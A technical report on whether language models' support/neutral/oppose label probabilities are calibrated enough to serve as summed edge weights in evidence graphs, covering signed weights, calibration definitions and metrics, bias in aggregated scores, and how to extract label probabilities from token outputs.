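# Language model label probabilities as edge weights: are they calibrated enough to add up evidence?

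## Turning label probabilities into edge weights

An evidence graph represents a claim and the passages of text that bear on it as nodes, with an edge joining each passage to the claim. Each edge has a weight, a number that shows whether the passage supports or opposes the claim and how strongly. Designers of fact-checking and question-answering systems use these graphs to weigh many passages at once, and some get the edge weights from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The model reads each passage alongside the claim and assigns a probability to each of three labels: support, neutral and oppose. A simple formula converts the three probabilities into an edge weight, and a weighted sum of the edge weights gives the claim a score. Whether the score is meaningful depends on what the probabilities measure and whether they still measure it when added together.

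### How a model labels a passage

The underlying task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In an evidence graph, the passage is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis, so entailment means that the passage supports the claim and contradiction means that it opposes the claim. The order matters because entailment may hold in only one direction. For example, "A tiger is asleep in the cage" entails "There is an animal in the cage", but not the reverse. *RADAR* (2026) draws edges between pairs of candidate answers and combines the two directions into one number by taking their geometric mean. Between a passage and a claim, only the direction from passage to claim matters.

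The neutral label most needs a rule. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) reserves "refuted" for evidence that states something incompatible with the claim, and assigns "insufficient" whenever the evidence does not address the claim. *LLMpedia* reports that without this rule, a naive judge mistakes a lack of evidence for refutation and overcounts false claims.

The probabilities can come from a small model trained only for NLI. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) used such a model to check scientific claims. The model compared one sentence at a time with the claim and returned three probabilities that sum to 1.

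A general language model takes more steps to produce label probabilities. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) gives the example of "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other token. If the prompt asks for one of three labels, "support", "neutral" and "oppose" each get some probability, and other tokens get the rest. Suppose the labels get 0.72, 0.064 and 0.016, which leaves 0.20 for other tokens. Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rescales this way to classify texts by moral values, using whichever label tokens appear among the model's most probable outputs. A probability computed from the output distribution is called a token probability.

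One can also ask the model to write out a probability, called a stated probability. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) does this because many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. All these methods produce label probabilities, meaning the probabilities a model gives to a fixed set of labels, but the values may differ between methods.

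Label probabilities also depend on how the model was trained. A base model learns to continue text. Post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn it into an assistant, changes which answers are most probable and by how much, so the same passage can receive different label probabilities before and after post-training.

### The signed weight and the claim score

The most direct way to put support and opposition on one scale is to subtract:

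signed weight = p(support) − p(oppose)

The result lies between −1, for certain opposition, and 1, for certain support. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this quantity to weight the edges of a graph whose nodes are steps in a model's reasoning. They repeatedly asked a language model whether each step supports, contradicts or is independent of each later one, until the shares of the answers were steady or they reached a sampling cap. The weight was the share of "support" answers minus the share of "contradict" answers.

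The rest of this report uses an invented example, the claim that drinking coffee every day lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes. Passage A is a newspaper column that states the claim almost word for word. Passage B summarizes a long-running study that found less diabetes among coffee drinkers, with a warning that their other habits may explain it. Passage C reports a trial in which coffee made no difference, and passage D is a review with findings in both directions.

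| Passage | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Signed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, newspaper column | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| B, long-running study | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C, trial | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| D, review | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |

Each signed weight is multiplied by a factor for how much its passage should count, such as the passage's relevance to the claim. The claim score is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the factors. If all four passages count equally, the score is the mean of the signed weights, 0.98 / 4 = 0.245, so the evidence leans modestly towards the claim.

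### What one number leaves out

If the review were replaced with a passage about the price of tea, to which the model gives (0, 1, 0), the signed weight would still be 0 and the claim score would stay at 0.245. But a reader would discard the tea passage, whereas the review would give them a reason to find out why studies disagree.

The lost information is easy to recover from the full distribution. If support is coded as 1, neutral as 0 and oppose as −1, the signed weight is the mean of the coded label, and the label's variance is p(support) + p(oppose) minus the square of the signed weight. The variance is 0.90 for the review and 0 for the tea passage. Storing either the variance or the neutral probability beside the weight lets a graph distinguish conflict from irrelevance.

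Labelling guidelines separate insufficient evidence from conflicting evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses four labels, including one for insufficient evidence and one for evidence that both supports and contradicts the claim. Under the guidelines in *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators reserve "conflicting" for claims about equally likely to be supported or refuted, and do not use it when they merely doubt that a supporting passage is strong enough. Even a full three-way distribution leaves a related ambiguity, since (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) could describe a review with mixed findings or a garbled sentence that certainly says one thing or the other. Machines have trouble separating insufficient from conflicting evidence in practice. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that in the second round of AVeriTeC, a shared test for fact-checking systems, every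 entry scored 0.1 or lower on both classes. A single scale from 0 to 1 also fails to separate them. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), one prompt asks a model to score whether the evidence suffices for a verdict, and the middle of the scale covers partial relevance, inconclusive findings and real conflict.

A system also loses information when it keeps only its confidence, the probability of the chosen label. If the label is "support" and the confidence is 0.7, the other 0.3 may be all neutral, which makes the signed weight 0.7, or all oppose, which makes it 0.4, or any mix of the two. If the label is "neutral" with the same confidence, the weight can be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3, so even its sign is unknown. Confidence therefore can't replace the full distribution, but working systems often report only the confidence. For example,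 in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025) use repeated questions to get a share for each of the three labels. Their simplest scheme then returns the winning label with its share as the confidence.

### Why not use the label alone

An alternative is to keep only the most probable label, the hard label, so that every edge is worth 1, 0 or −1. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) uses graphs whose edges are all 1 or −1. Hard labels are simple to read and suit logical methods. In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) classify pairs of statements as support, attack or neutral, then run a solver on the resulting graph to find sets of statements that together counter every attack on them. Their best classifier reached a macro-F1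 (a measure of labelling accuracy that counts each label equally) of 0.81, so a fair number of edges will be wrong, and an unweighted graph doesn't show which ones are doubtful.

Continuous weights keep that mark. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues give the usual reason for storing them: with hard labels, a sentence with an entailment probability of 0.95 and another with 0.60 would both become "entailment". Weights also respond smoothly to small changes. If the review in the example shifts from (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) to (0.46, 0.10, 0.44), its hard label becomes "support" and the mean of the hard labels is 0.50. If it shifts the same distance the other way, that mean is 0. The mean of the signed weights is 0.25 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

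Most of the experimental evidence for continuous scores comes from a related task, in which models grade other models' answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most probable grade with the mean of the distribution over grades. The mean agreed better with human preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons. Ties explain much of the difference. On a nine-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable grades were equal for 35% of the pairs of answers, and in 69% of those tied pairs the mean was still higher for the better answer. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, all much weaker than the models of late 2026, but rounding a score loses information in the same way for any model.

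Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove the general point that two distributions can share a hard score but have different expected values. For example, a grade of 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4 has a mean of 4.4, while a grade of 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4 has a mean of 3.6. The top grade is 4 in both cases. The mean is therefore a better summary than the top label, but it is still incomplete because different distributions can also share a mean, as those for the review and the tea passage do.

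### The argument for adding the weights

Anyone who adds signed weights and acts on the total relies on an argument with five premises, whether or not they have stated it.

1. Stable measurement: the same passage and claim yield the same label probabilities each time, however one words the request.
2. Calibration: stated chances match frequencies, so that of the passages given 0.6 for support, about 60% do support their claims.
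3. Strength: the weight reflects strength of support, which is how much the passage should change the probability of the claim.
4. A sound combining rule: the formula that merges the weights preserves their meaning.
5. Independence: the passages are separate pieces of evidence, and the model's errors on them are separate too.

If all five hold, the claim score measures how strongly the evidence as a whole favours the claim. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and each failure distorts the score differently.

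If edge weights vary between runs, the claim score can change when the evidence has not. For example, if passage B's weight is 0.50 in the first run and 0.30 in the second, the claim score drops from 0.245 to 0.195. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) repeated its original requests to a model that checked claims against cited passages, and 10% to 14% of the verdicts changed. Overall rates moved by no more than four points, which suggests that many of the changes cancelled out. Changes are much less likely to cancel out in a graph with only four edges.

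More evidence cannot correct the error caused by poor calibration. If a model overstates support so that every signed weight is 0.10 too high, the mean is also 0.10 too high, whether there are four passages or four hundred. Measures such as expected calibration error quantify the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

A model could be perfectly calibrated about labels and still mislead about strength. The newspaper column in the example says plainly that coffee lowers the risk, so "support" is almost certainly the right label, and it earns 0.88. The long-running study is far better evidence but hedges its conclusion, and it earns 0.50. When weights track clarity of wording, a sum rewards blunt sources over good ones. The two notions slip into each other easily: Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues introduce their probabilities as a sign of how confident the model is,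 and one sentence later treat 0.95 and 0.60 as different amounts of support. A question about strength looks different. The questionnaire in *The Facade of Truth* (2026) asks people to grade from 1 to 5 how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, and a grade of 3 means relevant support that is insufficient on its own. A reader can be quite certain that a passage deserves a 3. (The scale could not supply signed weights as it stands, because its lowest grade covers unrelated and contradicting evidence together.)

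Even perfect inputs give bad results if the rule for combining them is unsound. Ten passages with a weight of 0.50 have the same mean as one, so the mean doesn't reflect how much evidence has accumulated. Their sum, 5, does, but it is not a probability. Irrelevant passages also lower the mean. Adding four copies of the tea passage to the example halves it, to about 0.12, although they add no evidence about coffee. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues avoid this by leaving neutral out and dividing total support by total support plus total opposition. For the coffee claim, with equal relevance, that gives 2.15 out of 3.32, or 0.65, and adding purely neutral passages cannot lower it. The drawback is that the system can return a verdict when nearly all the probability is neutral. Of 1,025 claims with insufficient evidence, their NLI system labelled 978 as supported or contradicted, and in 61.5%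 of those errors more than nine-tenths of the weighted probability was neutral. In one case, the system returned "Support" because the 3% that was not neutral slightly favoured support.

If the column in the example is a write-up of the long-running study, the two are not independent, and the graph counts one finding twice. Three more columns that copy the first would raise the claim score from 0.245 to 0.52 without adding any evidence. *GraphEcho* (2026) tests AI agents for this weakness. It sets one supporting item against one opposing item, then adds four more versions of the supporting item. In a separate condition, it supplies five supporting items with distinct origins. *ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the problem by merging duplicate claims before drawing any edges.

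Rules that multiply probabilities are also vulnerable to dependence between them. King and colleagues estimate whether an AI agent has completed a task by multiplying the probabilities of the sub-claims that make up success, and they call the independence assumption a simplifying approximation. Two sub-claims at 0.8 each give 0.64 if they are independent, but 0.8 if they are always both true or both false. The model's errors can also be correlated. A model that reads "is associated with" as "causes" will do so in every passage that uses the phrase, and those errors add up, whereas independent errors would partly cancel.

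## What calibration means and what a sum of scores needs

The second premise, calibration, requires stated chances to match frequencies. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single forecast can't show whether the stated chances are calibrated, because a 70% chance of rain allows for dry days. Testing label probabilities likewise takes many passages, each with a true label to compare against. In practice, the true label is the one that careful human readers settle on, though they do not always agree.

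### Three definitions for three labels

Calibration has one meaning when there are two labels, but when there are three it has at least three meanings, which Silva Filho and colleagues set out. Let p(k) be the probability the model gives to label k, and let the top label be the most probable one.

- Confidence calibration looks only at the top label: P(true label = top label | p(top label) = c) = c. When the model's confidence is 0.7, it is right 70% of the time.
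- Classwise calibration checks every label separately, whether or not it came top: P(true label = k | p(k) = c) = c for each label k and each value c.
- Full calibration checks the whole distribution at once. Among passages that receive (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 60% support the claim, 30% are neutral and 10% oppose it, and the same goes for every other distribution the model produces.

The invented results below pass the test for confidence calibration and fail the classwise one.

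| Label probabilities (support, neutral, oppose) | Passages | Truly support | Truly neutral | Truly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 100 | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The confidence is 0.7 for all 200 passages, and the top label is right for 60 + 80 = 140 of them, or 70%. But only 60% of the passages given 0.7 for support actually support their claims, while 80% of those given 0.7 for oppose actually oppose them. The model's probability of support is too high in both groups, and pooling the groups hides this bias. The signed weights add up to 60 − 60 = 0, as if the evidence were evenly balanced, but the true labels, coded as 1, 0 and −1, add up to 65 − 95 = −30.

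The test would expose the problem if it conditioned on which label came top as well as on its probability, as *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes. "Support at 0.7" and "oppose at 0.7" would then each have to be right 70% of the time. Researchers often check less than this. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that earlier papers proposed corrections for many-label models but measured only the top label. It cites per-class measurements in which temperature scaling, a popular one-parameter correction, did worse than a method it had outperformed on the top label.

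Classwise calibration does not guarantee confidence calibration either. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 items in which classwise calibration holds for every label, yet predictions for the 20 items with a confidence of 0.4 are right only 35% of the time. Full calibration implies both of the other kinds, but checking it takes many hand-labelled passages. Cutting each of the three probabilities into tenths divides the possible distributions into 100 cells, so at 50 passages per cell the check would take 5,000 passages. Checking a single label takes ten bins and 500 passages. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of examples needed to test full calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels. Three labels are still manageable, and classwise calibration is enough on average for adding up signed weights.

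### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

The three measures of calibration most common in the literature need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each item, but developers of language models rarely publish the results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Anyone who builds an evidence graph therefore has to measure calibration on their own passages.

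Suppose a model labels ten passages. Four of the five labels it gives with confidence 0.9 are right, and two of the five it gives with confidence 0.6 are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the items into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

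Here that gives 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The four right labels at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. At 0.6, right labels contribute 0.16 each and wrong ones 0.36. The total is 2.25, which averaged over the ten labels gives a score of 0.225. With three possible labels, the score for a passage is the sum of the squared distances over all three. Passage B in the coffee example, with (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), scores 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26 if it truly supports the claim and 1.26 if it opposes it. This version runs from 0 to 2, and some authors halve it, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

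AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong labels make 24 pairs. The right label has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong label has higher confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged, no matter how poorly calibrated they become.

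The Brier score is the exact sum of two losses that the other measures keep separate. The calibration loss is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and the refinement loss is high when right and wrong items share the same confidence. In the example, the calibration loss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025 and the refinement loss is the remaining 0.200. Perfect recalibration could therefore lower the Brier score only to 0.200, and lowering it further would take a model that is better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

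### Calibrated and useless

Six of the ten labels in the example are right. If every label had a confidence of 0.6, the ECE would improve from 0.15 to 0, but the AUROC would drop to 0.5, no better than chance, and the Brier score would worsen from 0.225 to 0.240.

A program can also be calibrated on the whole distribution without reading anything. If half of all passages in a collection support their claims, 30% are neutral and 20% oppose them, a program that always answers (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is fully calibrated. It gives every edge in every graph a signed weight of 0.3. Suppose the collection has equal numbers of passages about well-supported claims and doubtful ones. For well-supported claims the true mix is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with a mean coded label of 0.6. For doubtful claims it is (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), with a mean of 0. Because the program gives both the same weight, its scores are on average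 0.3 too low for the well-supported claims and 0.3 too high for the doubtful ones.

Real models do a milder version of this. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, note that when an input gives no information about its class, a probabilistic classifier predicts that class's share of its training data. Passages that are hard for a model to read will thus tend to get weights near the average, and the weights of all the hard passages about a doubtful claim will err in the same direction. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, avoid the trivial solution by training their classifiers on an ordinary objective and using calibration on held-out data only to choose among the trained versions.

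### The faults of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns 100 labels a confidence of 0.65 and gets 75 right, then assigns another 100 a confidence of 0.75 and gets 65 right. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 raises the ECE to 0.10. The wide bin cancels the underestimate in the first group against the overestimate in the second, and hides that the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

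Narrow bins have the opposite fault, since they make a good model look miscalibrated when the test is small. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten passages a confidence of 0.7, the share of right labels will differ from 0.7 by about 0.11 on average, from chance alone. With 1,000 passages in the bin, the average gap is about 0.01. The gaps are taken as absolute values, so those above and below zero don't cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measures how this bias changes with the number of items and bins. It also cites a result that, with unlimited data, any binned estimate is too low.

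Reducing one of these faults makes the other worse. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, cite a bound under which the best number of bins grows as the cube root of the number of items. For 1,000 labelled passages, that is on the order of ten bins. The bound assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of ECE can be reliable in finite samples for every possible model. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by training a second classifier to predict the true label from the first one's probabilities, which also makes it easier to test whole distributions.

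Readers should therefore treat published ECEs of 0.04 and 0.06 as about the same unless the bins and sample sizes match. For adding up edges, the biggest problem with ECE is that its formula takes absolute values. It measures how far off the probabilities are but not whether they are too high or too low, and the error in a sum depends on that direction.

### The error of a sum

Let wᵢ be the signed weight of passage i, yᵢ its true label coded as 1, 0 or −1, and aᵢ its importance, the factor for how much it should count. The system computes S, and a perfect reader would compute T:

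S = Σ aᵢwᵢ  T = Σ aᵢyᵢ

Subtracting and taking expectations gives

E[S − T] = Σ aᵢbᵢ, where bᵢ = E[wᵢ − yᵢ]

The bias bᵢ is how much the signed weight overstates support, on average, for passages like passage i. The expected error of the sum is the sum of these biases, each multiplied by the importance of its passage, whether or not the errors are independent. Biases in opposite directions cancel, while a bias that the passages share accumulates. Classwise calibration makes the average bias zero when all passages count equally, because the average probability of support then matches the share of passages that support their claims, and likewise for oppose. In the table of 200 passages, every passage has a bias of 0.15, which gives the whole error of 200 × 0.15 = 30.

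Chance adds a second error, since even a correct probability of 0.7 leaves the label uncertain. If the labels vary independently around their expected values, their variances add, so the typical size of the random error grows only as the square root of the number of passages.

Suppose we count the supporting passages by adding up p(support). Suppose also that each probability is 0.05 too high and that each label has a variance of 0.2, which corresponds to a true chance of support of about 0.72 or 0.28. In a graph with four edges, the bias adds up to 0.2 and the random error is typically √(4 × 0.2), or about 0.9. Over 100 passages the bias is 5 and the random error about 4.5, and over 1,000 passages they are 50 and about 14. The two are equal at 80 passages, and the bias is larger beyond that.

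In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) used the model Qwen3 32B to sort 17,666,756 German tweets into those that antagonize someone, those that merely criticize, and the rest. With that many tweets, sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points. But when they labelled 1,000 random tweets by hand and averaged the model's errors, they found that it understated the share of criticism by 4.3 points, or about 760,000 tweets. They corrected the model's figure by subtracting the average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this correction removes the bias when the labelled sample comes from the same population. The estimate of the bias is still uncertain, and only more hand labels reduce that uncertainty. With 1,000 labels, Pournaki and Olbrich could estimate each share to within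 about 2.5 points.

A sum of scores can be right even if the model judges single passages poorly. In the simulations in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), adding up raw classifier scores gave bad estimates of how common a label was. After the scores were adjusted with a calibration curve fitted to labelled examples, their sum recovered the true share for both strong and weak classifiers, with wider intervals for the weak ones.

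### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Two scorers can have the same ECE but produce very different sums. Suppose there are 1,000 passages that each either support or oppose a claim. In one half, 70% support it and 30% oppose it. In the other half, the shares are reversed, so the true labels add up to about zero.

| | Probability for first half | Probability for second half | ECE | Sum of signed weights |
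|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.8 support | 0.8 oppose | 0.10 | 300 − 300 = 0 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.8 support | 0.6 oppose | 0.10 | 300 − 100 = 200 |
| Truth | 0.7 support | 0.7 oppose | | 200 − 200 = 0 |

Both scorers pick the right side 70% of the time and are off by 0.10 everywhere, so neither accuracy nor ECE distinguishes them. Scorer 1 is equally overconfident about each side, so its errors cancel in the total. Scorer 2 overstates support in both halves, so its total is wrong by 200, about seven times the random error of 29.

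Scorer 1's total is accurate only when the evidence is balanced. If all 1,000 passages were like the first half, its signed weights would add up to 600 and the true labels to about 400. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) describes a similar case. Zephyr, a small open model, put the share of hate speech in 500 tweets at 43.0%, the correct figure. It had missed 31.6% of the 215 hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the 285 harmless ones, so 68 mistakes in each direction cancelled out. With the same error rates and only 20% hateful tweets, it would have reported about 33%. A correct total on one collection therefore says little about whether the next total will be correct, and in an evidence graph every claim has its own mix of passages.

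A model's errors often lean in one direction. On tweets about abortion, Kotte found that all three 7-billion-parameter models he tested undercounted opposition. Opposition made up 67.5% of the tweets, but the models put it at between 27.9% and 43.9% and labelled much of the difference as neutral. Much stronger models are biased too, in directions that vary by model. In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the abstract of a cited paper supports a claim, contradicts it or gives too little information. GPT-5.4 recognized 62% of the supporting abstracts and labelled another 33% as too little information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 56% of the uninformative abstracts and labelled 34% as support. If support counts as 1, too little information as 0 and contradiction as −1, then 100 supporting abstracts add up to about 57 with GPT-5.4 instead of 100.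 With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 uninformative abstracts add up to about 24 instead of 0, so the total in a graph full of barely relevant passages would drift towards support.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Confusing support with neutral moves the sum by 1, and confusing support with oppose moves it by 2. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,584 Chinese conversations in which the last speaker was for, against or neutral towards some target. GPT-5.6 made 655 mistakes, 35 of which swapped for and against. Claude Sonnet 5 made 710, with 101 swaps. Jev, a cheaper model designed for choosing among fixed options, made 1,075, with 373 swaps. Swaps account for about a tenth of the total movement in the sum for GPT-5.6, a quarter for Claude Sonnet 5 and half for Jev. But Li and colleagues count both directions of each confusion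 together, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the movement would cancel.

### When importance follows the errors

Even an average bias of zero does not protect a weighted sum. For n passages, the expected error can be rewritten as

E[S − T] = n × (average importance × average bias + covariance of importance and bias)

Suppose 50 passages have an importance of 0.9 and a bias of 0.1, and 50 others have an importance of 0.3 and a bias of −0.1. The average bias is zero, so a plain sum would be right on average. The weighted sum would be too high by 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3. After dividing by the total importance of 60, the claim score would be 0.05 too high. A search engine that rates relevance by shared wording could cause this pattern if the model also tends to overrate passages that repeat the claim's words.

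Social scientists know this problem from demographic data. The standard method for guessing a voter's race in the United States combines surname with place of residence. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that this method too often labels Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as White, so the error will affect any analysis that involves income. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states more generally that in regressions on labels from a language model, the errors must average zero at every combination of values of the other variables. In an evidence graph, they must average zero at every level of importance.

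Overall calibration does not ensure accurate group estimates. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) calibrated race probabilities for voters and then added a language model's guesses. The guesses improved the predictions for individual voters, but both group estimates made from the combined probabilities were further from the truth than estimates made from the original, uncalibrated ones. The calibration step increased the bias even without the language model.

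A model's bias can also differ between groups. In the tweets that Pournaki and Olbrich studied, the model overstated antagonizing rhetoric by 1.5 points overall. It overstated it by 7.9 points for accounts with no clear political leaning and understated it by 2.6 points for right-leaning accounts. Applying a single correction to the whole collection would not have improved the comparison between those groups.

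### What each use requires

How good label probabilities must be depends on what a system does with them.

| Use | What it needs | What to measure on labelled passages |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a reader the most supportive passages first | Correct order | AUROC |
| Estimating how many passages in a collection support their claims | Zero average bias over the collection | Mean signed error |
| Computing a weighted claim score | Zero bias after weighting by importance | Mean signed error, weighted by importance |
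| Comparing claims, topics or sources | Equal bias in each group, ideally zero | Mean signed error in each group |
| Acting on a single edge, or multiplying probabilities | Correct probabilities at every level | Classwise calibration, Brier score |

The mean signed error is the easiest of these to estimate because it needs no bins. With a label variance of 0.2, its standard error on 400 hand-labelled passages is about 0.022, small enough to detect a bias of 0.05. Checking every probability level for every label takes several times as many passages, and checking each topic separately multiplies the number again.

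Deciding whether to accept a single edge requires the strictest calibration. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, it makes sense to accept a claim when its probability of being true exceeds 0.8. This works only if 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true, and errors elsewhere on the scale can't make up for an error there. Rules that pool several probabilities for the same event by adding their log-odds are especially sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. Reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.95 raises the total log-odds by 1.65, while reporting 0.54 instead of 0.50 raises it by 0.16.

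## Probabilities read from label tokens

One call to the model yields token probabilities for all three labels, so obtaining them takes little compute. But a system has to extract them in several steps, and a mistake at any step distorts the edge weight, even if the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

### From the prompt to three numbers

The prompt has to stop exactly where the answer starts. Plaud and colleagues, who had models judge statements true or false, list the options as A and B, ask for A or B only, and end with "Answer:", so that the next token is the label. A prompt for the coffee example would give the claim and the passage, list the three labels and stop at the same word. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities:

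p(token) = e^(logit of the token) / Σ e^(logit), summed over all tokens

Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, known as log-probabilities. Suppose "support", "neutral" and "oppose" have log-probabilities of −0.33, −2.75 and −4.14. Exponentiating these gives the 0.72, 0.064 and 0.016 of the earlier example. Dividing each by their total (renormalising) then gives the label probabilities for the newspaper column.

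The division cancels the sum over all tokens, so only the differences between the label logits matter. With two labels, the log-odds of support equal the logit of "support" minus the logit of "oppose". Adding a constant to the "support" logit raises the log-odds by that constant for every passage, and adding it to the "oppose" logit lowers them by the same amount. Some label biases shift the log-odds this way, and so does a method for recovering hidden probabilities.

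### Probability that goes to other tokens

Renormalising hides how much probability the labels originally had. If they had 0.0072, 0.00064 and 0.00016, the newspaper column would still get the same label probabilities, although 99.2% of the probability went to other tokens. Chat models tend to have this problem because they often open with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites evidence that the first-token probabilities of such models match their accuracy poorly.

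Some of the missing probability may belong to other spellings of the labels. "Support", "support" and "support" with a space in front can be three different tokens, and a program that looks up only one misses the probability of the others. How text splits into tokens depends on the model and the preceding characters, so Plaud and colleagues looked up the label tokens separately for each model, in the context of the prompt. It is safer to add up the variants' probabilities and store the total for all labels beside the edge weight, because a low total suggests the model was likely to write something other than a label.

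### Labels that span several tokens

Many labels are longer than one token. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had Llama models label claims SUPPORTS or REFUTES. Llama splits SUPPORTS into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES into "REF" and "UTES". The probability of a whole label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so De Lima and colleagues added up the tokens' log-probabilities.

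The label with the most probable first token isn't always the most probable label. Suppose "S" has a probability of 0.50 and "REF" 0.40. "S" can also begin other words, so suppose "UPPORT" follows it only 70% of the time, and that the remaining tokens are certain. Then SUPPORTS has a probability of 0.35 and REFUTES 0.40. De Lima and colleagues report that such disagreements are rare, but they also record the first-token probabilities so that they can check. If two labels share their first token, as "not supported" and "not enough information" probably would, that token can't distinguish them.

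A label can also appear at different points in the output. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, studied Llama Guard, a family of models that write "unsafe" followed by codes for the kinds of harm in a text, such as S1 and S3. Reading a code's probability at the point where the model wrote it ignores every other output that could have contained the code. Their method instead follows the likely continuations token by token, drops any path whose probability falls below one in ten million, and adds up the probabilities of the paths that produce the code. This raised the AUROC for Llama Guard 3 from 0.777 to 0.906 on synthetic test data and from 0.640 to 0.805 on a public benchmark. Multiplying the probabilities along the single written path did not help. Adding up paths offers less benefit when a model chooses among three exclusive labels,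 since the label normally appears only once, at the start of the output. A higher AUROC also doesn't show that the summed probabilities are calibrated.

### Labels missing from the list

Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens, often the top 20. Chen and colleagues had models answer 1 or 0 for each moral value and looked for both digits in that list. If only one appeared, they gave it a probability of 1.

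Counting a missing label as zero has little effect on a plain sum. If the 20 listed tokens have a combined probability of 0.9999, the missing label has at most 0.0001. But a rule that adds log-odds treats a probability of 1 as infinite support, which no amount of contrary evidence can outweigh. Giving the missing label its largest possible probability, here 0.0001, caps the log-odds at about 9.2.

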